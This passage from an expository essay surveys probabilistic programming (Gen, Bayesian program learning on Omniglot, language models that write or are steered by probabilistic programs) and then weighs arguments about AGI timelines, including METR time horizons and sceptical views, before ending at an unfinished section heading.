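Venture was an attempt at a general-purpose language. Earlier systems often reran an entire program after changing one choice, so ten times as much data could mean a hundred times as much work. Venture tracks which choices depend on which and reruns only the affected parts, so the work grows tenfold. Users can also combine inference methods and apply different ones to different parts of a model. Mansinghka and colleagues left open whether this would make the language fast enough for general use.

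*Picture* (Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a computer vision language of the same name, which was the programme's most vivid demonstration. A Picture program describes how to draw a scene, for instance a face with a random shape, texture, lighting and viewing angle. Inference then searches for a scene whose drawing resembles a given photograph. The comparison can use features from a neural network instead of raw pixels, and another learned component can suggest good starting points for the search. Programs of fewer than 50 lines reconstructed faces, body poses and simple objects in three dimensions from single images. However, a person still had to specify how the images arise for each task.

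Gen, which came out of the same laboratory as Venture, makes it easier to write custom inference. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) observe in *Gen* that practitioners routinely adapt the algorithm to the problem because automatic methods are too slow. One of their examples fits a straight line to points that include some outliers. Generic random changes eventually find the line. A user of Gen can speed this up by adding an old trick from computer vision, which draws lines through a few randomly chosen points and checks how many others lie close to them. Gen still applies the correct acceptance rule, so a poor suggestion slows inference but doesn't bias the answer. On a range of problems, including estimating body pose from a depth image, Gen was typically ten or more times as fast as Venture and another flexible language, Turing.

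These gains came partly from giving up DARPA's original hope that people could use machine learning without being experts in inference. For difficult models, the best results came from experts who wrote their own inference code. Free deep learning libraries, by contrast, opened up the field to newcomers, because gradient descent works tolerably well on many different networks without redesign.

### Learning a character from one example

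The best-known achievement of probabilistic programming is a model of handwriting, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They had collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. Omniglot is almost the reverse of ImageNet, with many categories and few examples of each, and it records pen movements as well as the finished images.

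Their method, Bayesian program learning, represents each character as a small program for drawing it. A program that writes such programs works as follows:

1. Choose how many strokes the character has, and how many sub-strokes make up each stroke.
2. Choose each sub-stroke from a library of common pen movements.
3. Choose how each stroke relates to the earlier ones, for example whether it begins at the end of another or branches off its middle.
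4. To produce one drawing of the character, vary the movements slightly, as a hand would, and turn the path into an inked image.

Lake and colleagues learned the library and all the probabilities from 30 of the alphabets. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, the computer traces plausible pen paths through the ink, then refines the most probable ones into a handful of likely drawing programs. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, it calculates how probable that image would be if one of these programs had produced it, with small adjustments to the pen movements.

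In the main test, people and machines were given one image of a new character and had to pick out the same character from 20 in its alphabet that someone else had drawn.

| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Siamese network, trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard deep convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Hierarchical deep model | 34.8% |

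The same model could also draw characters. In what Lake and colleagues called a visual Turing test, people and the model each produced new examples of an unfamiliar character, and judges tried to tell which set was the machine's. The judges were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only 3 of the 48 did reliably better than chance. When the task was to invent new characters that would fit a given alphabet, the judges were right 49% of the time.

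The comparison with neural networks needs some care because Bayesian program learning had access to pen movements and a theory of handwriting built in by its designers, whereas the networks learned from images alone. The result is good evidence that the right structure allows learning from very little data, but it doesn't show that a computer can find such a structure by itself. The program can also only read and draw characters.

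Four years later, the same three researchers reviewed progress in *The Omniglot challenge: a 3-year progress report* (2019). Many groups had worked on recognition, but often on an easier version with alternatives from different alphabets and more training data. With additional data, one network had reduced its error rate on the within-alphabet test to 1.5%, lower than people's. Under the original conditions, the prototypical network, a popular type of network for learning from few examples, had an error rate of 13.7%. Few groups had attempted the drawing tasks, and no neural network could do everything the 2015 model could. In *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020), Feinman and Lake kept the stroke-by-stroke program but used neural networks to learn the probabilities of strokes and their positions. Like the 2015 model, theirs could handle several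 of the tasks.

### Where people use it

*Logic + probabilistic programming + causal laws* notes that probabilistic programming is widely used in statistics and data analysis. The Stan project reports thousands of users across the sciences, engineering and business. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, epidemiologists at Imperial College London used Stan to estimate how much restrictions in 11 European countries had slowed the virus.

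Drug dosing illustrates why the method suits such work. *Flexible and efficient Bayesian pharmacometrics modeling using Stan and Torsten, Part I* (Margossian, Zhang and Gillespie, 2022) shows how to model what happens to a drug in the body. Pharmacologists already have equations for how a drug enters and leaves the blood, but they don't know how fast this happens in each patient, and they may have only a few blood samples per person. A probabilistic program can draw each patient's rates from a distribution for the whole population, so that data from one patient improve the estimates for the others. The posterior also gives the uncertainty about each rate, which matters for choosing a safe dose.

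Biologists have used Gen in a similar way to work out which proteins in a cell influence which others. *Inferring signaling pathways with probabilistic programming* explains that without the language, they would have to derive a formula for the probability of the data, implement it, and then write an inference algorithm for it, with many chances to make mistakes at each stage.

In all these cases experts know a good deal about how the data arise, the data are scarce, and a wrong answer that looks certain would do harm. Developers of a general-purpose assistant have plenty of data but no such knowledge to start from.

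### Two lasting limits

Slow inference is partly an engineering problem, and successive languages have made progress on it. But in a language that can express every program, no inference algorithm can be fast for all of them. For example, a program could draw a random password, scramble it with the kind of function that websites use to store passwords, and observe the scrambled result. Inference would then have to recover the password. Engineers design these functions so that the output for a nearly correct guess doesn't show that the guess is close. MCMC therefore can't approach the password through gradual improvements, and sequential Monte Carlo has no basis for selecting some guesses over others.

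Models written by hand impose a different kind of limit. More computing power gives a better approximation to the posterior, but only for the model as written. In the example with the jar, the program allows for fair and two-headed coins. If the jar also contains coins that land heads 90% of the time, a faster computer will only give more precise probabilities for the wrong list of possibilities. In deep learning, larger networks and more data improve the model itself, but probabilistic programming has had no comparable way to improve a model with more computing power.

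Program induction is the natural remedy, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Bayesian program learning limits the search by making all its programs follow one template. DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, turns pieces that recur in the solutions into new building blocks, and trains a neural network to guess which blocks a new task will need. But people still choose the small language it starts from for each type of task. Language models add a combination these systems lacked, broad knowledge of everyday life and the ability to write code.

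### Language models that write the programs

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues built a system that writes a new probabilistic program for each situation. They propose it as a theory of human thinking. People can't reason carefully about everything they know at once, so perhaps they assemble a small model of whatever seems relevant and reason within that.

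The situations are short descriptions of sports tournaments. In one, Kay beats Avery at tug-of-war but pulls a shoulder muscle. The system uses Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, in four steps, and then standard inference:

1. Llama translates the observations and questions into code, using functions that don't exist yet, such as one for whether an athlete has pulled a muscle.
2. It writes out relevant background knowledge in ordinary language, such as that an injury weakens an athlete in later matches. In the same step, it lists which quantities depend on which others. It produces eight versions, scores them and keeps the best.
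3. It writes a program that defines all the missing functions.
4. The system checks that the program runs. If it doesn't, Llama tries again.
5. Rejection sampling computes the answers.

Simplified, the program for Kay's tournament is:

```
strength of each athlete = random, the same in every match
effort in each match = random, tending to be higher for strong athletes
pulled_muscle in each match = true with probability 0.05
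pull = strength × effort
if the athlete pulled a muscle in an earlier match, pull = pull × 0.7
observe: Kay beats Avery in match 1 and pulls a muscle
return: the probable winner of the next match
```

The numbers 0.05 and 0.7 are Llama's guesses. Once they are in the program, it computes every answer from the same assumptions, so its conclusions about Kay's strength, effort and next match can't contradict one another.

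Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments. In the first, 78 people read detailed explanations of how strength and effort, or strength and shooting accuracy, determine the result in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon. In the second, 80 people read only a brief outline and had to fill in the rest. In the third, 20 people added comments, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink, and another 20 judged the resulting situations. Participants answered eight questions about each situation, giving five answers to each question, which they could spread out to express uncertainty.

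The system's answers generally matched the participants' answers about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other. The same Llama model alone, with or without a chain of thought, usually matched them less closely. It tended to overreact to surprises, for example by rating a previously successful athlete as weak after one lost race. The gap between Llama alone and the full system was largest in the third experiment, where no program written in advance could have covered the comments. In biathlon, however, Llama alone did about as well as the full system.

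Three features of the study weaken the case for the programs. The system's instructions included worked programs for the other sports, while Llama on its own received only the instructions given to people, so some of the advantage may come from the examples. The third experiment used only nine situations, which the researchers chose from 81 comments, keeping those about a single athlete and a single fact. The system also couldn't handle "from now on" or "after match 4" until the researchers supplied an example of how to represent the order of events. Llama-3.1-70B is also far weaker than the best models of December 2026. Wong and colleagues expected stronger reasoning models to answer better on their own and to write better programs, but their results don't show which improvement would be larger.

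### Training a language model on posteriors

Probabilistic programs can also help train language models. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) addresses a gap in current training: reinforcement learning on checkable answers works for mathematics and code, but many everyday questions have no single right answer to check. For example, after a few matches, the best answer to "how strong is Jamal?" is a range of possible strengths, each with a probability.

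They had a language model invent nearly 15,000 situations from sports, healthcare and other areas, with about 60,000 questions, and write a Pyro program for each situation. Inference then produced a posterior for every question. Next they trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, to reproduce these posteriors. Instead of a single correct token, the target is a distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to 100:

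loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

The sum runs over the possible answers, pₖ is the posterior probability of answer k, and qₖ is the probability that the language model gives to the corresponding token. The loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's average answers with people's using R², which is 1 if the model's answers follow people's perfectly and 0 if the two have no linear relation. On sports situations that the model had not seen in training, Llama-3-8B scored 0.509 before the training and 0.775 after it. The programs from Wong and colleagues' system scored 0.769. The small network had learned to answer about as much like people as the programs did, without writing or running a program. A version trained only on sports also came closer to the posteriors for healthcare, so it had learned more than facts about athletes.

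The training also had some effect on tests unrelated to the programs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, Llama's accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to 11. A much simpler correction, which rescales all the model's probabilities by a single number, reduced the gap to 10 points. Using both reduced it to 7, so for this purpose the posteriors are a useful addition to the simpler method but not a replacement for it. Training on the full posterior worked better than training on its average, which suggests that the information about uncertainty mattered.

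Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro was further from the program's posteriors than even the untrained Llama-3-8B. This is weaker evidence against Gemini than it seems, because the test counts the program's posterior as the correct answer. A language model wrote that program, and another reasonable program would give different numbers. Zhang and colleagues checked some of their programs against those of Wong and colleagues and found close agreement, but they acknowledge that the training can only be as good as the programs.

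### Steering generated text

Sequential Monte Carlo can also control what a language model writes. A language model resembles a probabilistic program because it makes a series of random choices, one for each token. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) uses this resemblance. The user states a condition for the whole text, and the system approximates the posterior, which is the distribution of texts left after sampling from the model many times and discarding those that fail the condition.

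Suppose a language model must write a text in which no word has more than five letters. The obvious method is to block every longer word. After "The prime", the likely next word is "minister", which is too long, so the model has to continue with something odd. Sequential Monte Carlo develops many texts in parallel and weights each by the total probability of its permitted next words. If that total is 2% after "The prime" and 60% after "The king", a copy of the second text is 30 times as likely to survive, so the system usually drops the first one early.

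Loula and colleagues applied the method to more practical requirements in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025), including writing valid database queries and code that runs. Small open models using the method outperformed models more than eight times their size. As with the coin flips, this works because a program can evaluate unfinished text.

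Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, use the same view of language models to reduce computation. When a model writes code to solve a problem, it calculates probabilities for many alternatives at every token and then discards them. Asked to add the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime, a model might write `return 0 + 2`, which is wrong because 0 isn't positive. Garg and colleagues turn the digits and operators in such code back into random choices, with the probabilities the model gave them. An ordinary processor can then draw variants such as `return 2 + 2` with very little computation and without running the model again. With the same number of model runs, accuracy rose by up to 7% on tests of mathematics and programming. The method assumes that the model would have written the same code after a different digit, which is often false.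 It also produces many wrong variants, so it needs a checker to pick out the right one.

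## The view that deep learning will reach general AI soon

People who expect general AI within a few years mostly argue that a small number of general methods can learn almost any kind of thinking, so progress doesn't require a separate invention for each human ability. They add that these methods are improving at a rate that can be measured and projected forward. The argument about general methods is older than the language models that now provide most of the evidence for it.

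### Karnofsky's argument of 2016

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) compares transformative AI with the industrial revolution and also gives more concrete tests. For example, AI would count as transformative if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.

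The argument begins with the possibility that different activities, such as studying physics and writing a memo, rely on the same underlying algorithm. If the brain reuses a few algorithms in this way, a few broadly applicable methods could bring rapid progress in many areas at once. If every activity needs its own algorithm, AI can only advance through many specialised insights. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either possibility. Most earlier progress in AI had looked specialised, but deep learning was starting to change that. It had become the dominant method in speech recognition as well as vision. On a standard set of recorded conversations, the error rate fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011 when researchers switched to deep networks, and to about 8% by 2015. DeepMind's Atari system had learned many games without special tuning for each.

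Karnofsky then looked for obstacles. Three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, later joined by three others, were listing "core open problems", types of reasoning that people can do and that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Karnofsky thought that the list was not clearly long, that many of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. He thought one to three further advances as general as deep learning might be enough. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several hard steps, some involving slow experiments and regulators. He gave such meat at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same 20 years.

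Failing to find an obstacle is fairly weak evidence that none exists. Karnofsky acknowledged that the group might have overlooked many problems and his main advisers were friends, not a representative sample of the field. He was highly confident only that the probability was at least 1%.

Karnofsky did not include the list in his post, and the only open problem he named was unsupervised learning, or learning from data without labels. He thought this could turn out to be very hard and slow the whole field down. Pretraining has largely solved it for text, although language models need far more text than any person reads. Karnofsky also mentioned that researchers had struggled to combine deep learning with symbolic and logical reasoning. In 2026 language models wrote proofs of famous conjectures, and the proof checker Lean verified them step by step. His advisers worried less about creativity.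 They expected new ideas to come fairly easily once a system had a good model of the problem and a way to evaluate solutions, and AI now does mathematics in roughly this way.

The decade since then has supported the idea that a few methods can produce many abilities. The same method, training a transformer first on text and then by reinforcement learning, now produces essays, software and proofs. This would be surprising if each of these activities needed its own algorithm. It is weaker evidence about abilities that the method hasn't yet produced, because those could need a new one.

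### Several drivers at once

Karnofsky had to rely on the judgement of a handful of researchers. By 2025 there was much more to measure, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, based his argument on four causes of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, and better software for running agents. Todd argued that all four were still improving, so there was good reason to expect better models.

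Progress is less likely to stop when it has several drivers. OpenAI's pretraining stalled after GPT-4, but the other drivers kept its models improving. Someone who looked only at pretraining would have wrongly predicted that progress would end.

Small improvements in reliability also have large effects on long projects. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of such projects. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90%. An agent with a small error rate e per step has an even chance of getting through about 0.69/e steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of project it can manage. If better training and software cut the error rate by the same proportion every few months, the length of feasible projects grows exponentially. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes,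 so they may do better than this simple model predicts.

However, the drivers all use computing power that companies buy from the same budgets, so a shortage of chips or investors would slow them all. Part of the recent speed may also be temporary. If a company starts by using 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can increase the amount for reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling the total. After that, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total computing power.

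The limits of reinforcement learning are also harder to predict than those of pretraining. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, an early 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, answered that he still held "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he had written down in 2017. He also said that models had progressed from the level of a smart high school student to that of a professional about as he expected, give or take a year or two.

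### How METR measures the length of tasks

The evaluator METR has turned progress on long projects into a single number, the time horizon, which rates the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and falls back on estimates where it has no reliable timings.
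2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and an automatic test scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success at each task length, then finds the length at which that chance is one half.

The curve has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β. If β were 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under 7 hours, and 20% of the time on tasks that take 108 hours.

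The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must also be a coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

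When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and that had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached six or seven hours by November 2026. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

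Individual figures have wide margins of error, because timing people on very long tasks is slow and expensive. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its existing tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November update added much longer tasks.

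### Extending the line

Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling every d months, the horizon reaches H hours after this many months:

d × log₂(H/27)

| Horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

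The starting horizon makes little difference to these dates. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Todd estimates the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 40 hours would bring each date in the fast column forward by only two months. The doubling time matters much more, especially for long horizons, and estimates of it have changed. The trend that Ziegler and colleagues found in March 2025 implied that models would reach a horizon of a working month in the second half of 2029, about two years later than the latest figures suggest.

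Requiring higher reliability makes the predicted dates later. With β equal to 1, the horizon at 80% success is a quarter of the horizon at 50%, so reaching the same horizon at 80% takes two more doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. Reaching it at 99% takes 6.6 more doublings than at 50%, or about two years. METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure 99% horizons accurately, so the two-year estimate assumes that the curve holds well beyond the data.

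### From long tasks to general AI

None of these dates is a forecast of general AI. In 2025 Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that many people had misread METR's original study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It said the study had little to do with AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since sped up, which weakens the case against those forecasts. But predicting general AI from the trend still requires assuming that it will continue, that METR's tasks represent work in general, and that some finite time horizon is enough.

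The trend has a good record. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it had seen no sign of a slowdown. The horizon has doubled roughly 15 times since 2019 and would reach a working year after only about six more doublings. But METR's Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that the projected dates only extend the trend on METR's own tasks, without accounting for real-world factors or changes in how fast computing power grows. If the gains from shifting computing power to reinforcement learning run out, the doubling time may well return to seven months, which would delay reaching a working year by less than two years.

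The assumption that the tasks are representative is harder to defend. Nearly all of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions. The human times are therefore closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project well. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that none of the tasks involve dealing with other agents and very few penalize a single mistake, both of which METR lists as differences from real work. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

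That conclusion is too strong, because the argument for general AI soon requires horizons to grow at similar rates across fields, not to be equal. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differ in length. Suppose the horizon for some kind of work is one hundredth as long as for software but doubles just as quickly. It is then 6.6 doublings behind, so at the current pace it would reach software's present level in about two years.

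OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some evidence from actual work inside an AI company. It estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks by themselves. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at that success rate had roughly doubled or more in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's original trend, though the length itself is far below 27 hours.

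Naam uses a higher standard, an 80% success rate, and is much less impressed. Allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates that AI meets this standard only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. Growth in real work therefore looks fast if a 50% success rate is good enough, but slow if people need to rely on the result. A 50% success rate can be very useful when answers are easy to check, as with proofs, but a manager who has to review every answer may save little time.

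There is also no agreed horizon at which AI counts as general. A month is a plausible choice because people rarely work for longer than that without dividing a project into parts or consulting someone. If an agent could complete a month's work and leave good notes for the next agent, the work might be able to continue indefinitely. But METR points out that most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks with a score at the end. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from knowing the organisation and its customers. This knowledge takes years to acquire, and self-contained tests exclude it by design. Success on month-long or even year-long tasks of METR's kind would therefore not show that an AI could learn a job in this way.

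One version of the argument avoids some of these difficulties. According to Kinniment, the main reason to care about 167-hour tasks is that AI able to do them could speed up AI research. On this view, AI needs to be good only at the work most similar to METR's tasks, and it would then help researchers develop the remaining abilities. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 follows similar reasoning.

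### What the companies' leaders expect

Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, avoids the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a system smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker would, spend days or weeks on a task by itself, and run as millions of copies. This standard is much higher than the abilities of a well-educated adult, though it doesn't require the system to have a body.

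In January 2026 Amodei thought this could be two years away (Semafor, *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*). In June he called it likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028 (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). He gave no probability that they would continue. By September he thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and he called for slower improvement so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Slower improvement would also push his date back.

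In September 2026 OpenAI, which Sam Altman leads, announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a narrower milestone than general AI. The target does not show how likely OpenAI is to succeed. The company's October figures show that its agents still failed on about half of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but their success rate had doubled since March, and 17 months remained before the target date.

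Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has been more cautious. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he kept to his earlier estimate of about a 50% chance that a system would have all human cognitive abilities by 2030, and thought that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. Karnofsky had suggested a similar number, one to three, ten years earlier, before the transformer and reasoning models were developed.

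The leaders' forecasts deserve some weight because they see unreleased models and internal measurements. But they also have a commercial interest in making big promises to investors, which is a reason to discount what they say. Amodei's forecast and Karnofsky's 10% both go back to discussions among the same small group of researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

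## The view that an essential part is still missing

Hassabis's "one or two more breakthroughs" could be a small reservation or a large one. If general AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, progress in language models is poor evidence about when it will arrive, because that progress would look much the same whether the idea is two years away or forty. Many researchers have doubts of this kind. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 experts, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The doubters disagree about what is missing.

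### Building models of the world

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of learning. Pattern recognition means finding features that predict a label or a reward. Model building means working out what causes what, which also lets a person explain events, imagine how they could have gone differently and make plans. Lake and colleagues think that human thought is mostly model building and that the deep networks of the time mostly recognised patterns.

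The paper's main example is Frostbite, one of the Atari games that DeepMind's system learned. The player builds an igloo by jumping on moving ice floes. DeepMind's network trained for about 924 hours of game time, almost 500 times as long as the professional tester practised, and reached less than 10% of the tester's score. Improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but one of them scored below 3.5% after two hours of play, little better than random moves. In an informal trial, two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play, practised for at most 20 minutes and matched or beat the tester's average.

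People can also change the goal. Someone who understands Frostbite can try to lose as quickly as possible, or to beat a friend by only a few points. The network would need retraining for each new goal.

Lake and colleagues attribute the difference to several human abilities. Intuitive physics develops first. By about two months, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths and not pass through each other. Intuitive psychology is the expectation that other people have goals and pursue them efficiently. It lets a beginner who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite infer that birds are dangerous without losing a life. People also compose new concepts from familiar parts, and they learn to learn, meaning earlier tasks make later ones easier.

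Probabilistic programs suit this account because they can describe causes. Lake and colleagues discuss a model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. Simplified, it is:

```
positions = what the eye sees, with small random errors
weights = random, near those typical for wood
simulate gravity and collisions for a few seconds
return: does the tower fall?
```

Running the program many times gives a probability that the tower falls. Changing a line lets one ask what would happen if the blocks were made of lead or if someone glued two together. By contrast, the neural network PhysNet needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to predict only whether a tower of two to four blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs and beat them on synthetic images.

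Similar programs can model other people. Suppose B blocks A's path to a box. B seems to be hindering A, unless the box contains something harmful that A doesn't know about, in which case B is helping. A list of visual cues would need a new exception for each such case. A program in which A and B choose actions according to their goals and beliefs covers all of them, and inference works back from the actions to the goals. Programs also support composition, since they can call smaller programs, and learning to learn, since earlier tasks can set the probabilities for new ones, as in the handwriting model.

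Lake and colleagues did not claim that engineers must build these abilities in by hand. They left open whether children are born with them or learn them, and they thought that future neural networks might acquire them. They also said their paper had little bearing on AI that doesn't try to resemble human thinking. Extending their argument to general AI requires the further premise that some important work can't be learned without human-like efficiency. This is plausible for work where experience is scarce, such as running a company merger, which nobody can practice 500 times.

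### "All", "some" and unknown objects

Sarah Constantin, who blogs as srconstantin, gave a more abstract argument in 2017. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People reason with "all" and "some". After seeing 999 mortal men, one can predict that the next will be mortal too. Knowing that all men are mortal, one can deduce it. The deduction requires predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to "and", "or" and "not".
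2. Nobody knows a general way to give such statements probabilities that obey the laws of probability.
3. Part of the difficulty is that data don't come divided into objects. If the data are images of 64 by 64 pixels, one first has to say which patterns are men and how many men there are, and the answer should survive a switch to 128 by 128 pixels. A category that survives is a concept. A mere cluster of similar images is only a "percept".
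4. A neural network is a simplified probabilistic model. If each weight had a probability distribution instead of a single value, training would be a form of Bayesian inference.
5. So if nobody can solve a problem with a Bayesian network, a model made of variables that depend on one another with given probabilities, nobody can solve it with a neural network either, except where efficiency and scale make the difference.

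Constantin concluded that strong AI within the next hundred years or so would need a conceptual breakthrough. Large networks might instead discover concepts without anyone understanding how, but Constantin thought this was about as likely as accidentally finding a cure for cancer in a huge pile of biological data.

Probabilistic programs partly answer the third step. A program can randomly sample the number of people in a scene, then their positions, then the pixels. Inference from a photograph gives a probability for each possible number of people. It also gives a probability for "everyone here is wearing a hat", which is the share of posterior runs in which that is true. But the programmer has already supplied the concept of a person, which was the harder part of the problem.

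The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a special case can be easier to solve than the general one. The step would hold if no Bayesian network could represent a solution, but the premise is only that nobody knows how to find one. For example, there is no general formula for fifth-degree equations that uses only arithmetic and roots, but x⁵ = 32 is easy to solve, with x = 2. Constantin acknowledged a similar point after a reader, Thomas Colthurst, noted that a standard inference algorithm provably works in networks without loops but not in Bayesian networks in general.

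The exception for efficiency and scale has also turned out to be very large. Engineers never worked out how to write a Bayesian network that could program a computer or prove a theorem, but gradient descent found weights that can do both, given enough text and computing power. A language model can also write out its reasoning, so it can handle "all" in sentences or code without giving every general statement a consistent probability, which people don't manage either. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, is a statement about all the nontrivial zeros of a function.

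This doesn't settle whether networks have concepts in Constantin's sense, especially as Lean did the checking. Constantin also thought strong AI would very likely need some further advance, even if only a minor one such as a new type of network. That more modest claim has held up well, as the transformer and reinforcement learning on checkable answers have since proved at least as important as that.

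### Scaling probabilistic programs

ProbComp (2026), a probabilistic computing project linked to MIT, proposes to supply the missing part by making probabilistic programs much larger. It calls this an "alternative shot-on-goal for AGI". Engineers would write some of the code, and computers would learn the rest from data or generate it from descriptions in ordinary language. This addresses the old problem that more computing power could not improve a model written by hand.

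ProbComp reports that its existing software needs about 20 times fewer lines of code than experts' handwritten programs and runs at least as fast. This is a gain in programmers' productivity over other code for the same kind of inference, so it is little evidence of how capable the resulting AI could become. ProbComp's energy figure is less firm, because it describes experimental hardware that "can be" 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient. The figure also applies only to probabilistic programming workloads, so a chip that excels at sampling would neither make language models cheaper to run nor replace them.

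ProbComp has not yet achieved the largest gains it hopes for. It thinks it "may be possible" to build AI that runs on tens of watts, roughly as much power as a brain uses, learns in real time from one or a few unlabelled examples, and adapts to new tasks without retraining. It also reports that MIT's tools have beaten machine learning in several application areas since 2019. None of this is yet comparable to a general-purpose assistant, and ProbComp gives no timeline for its approach.

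### Marcus and symbols

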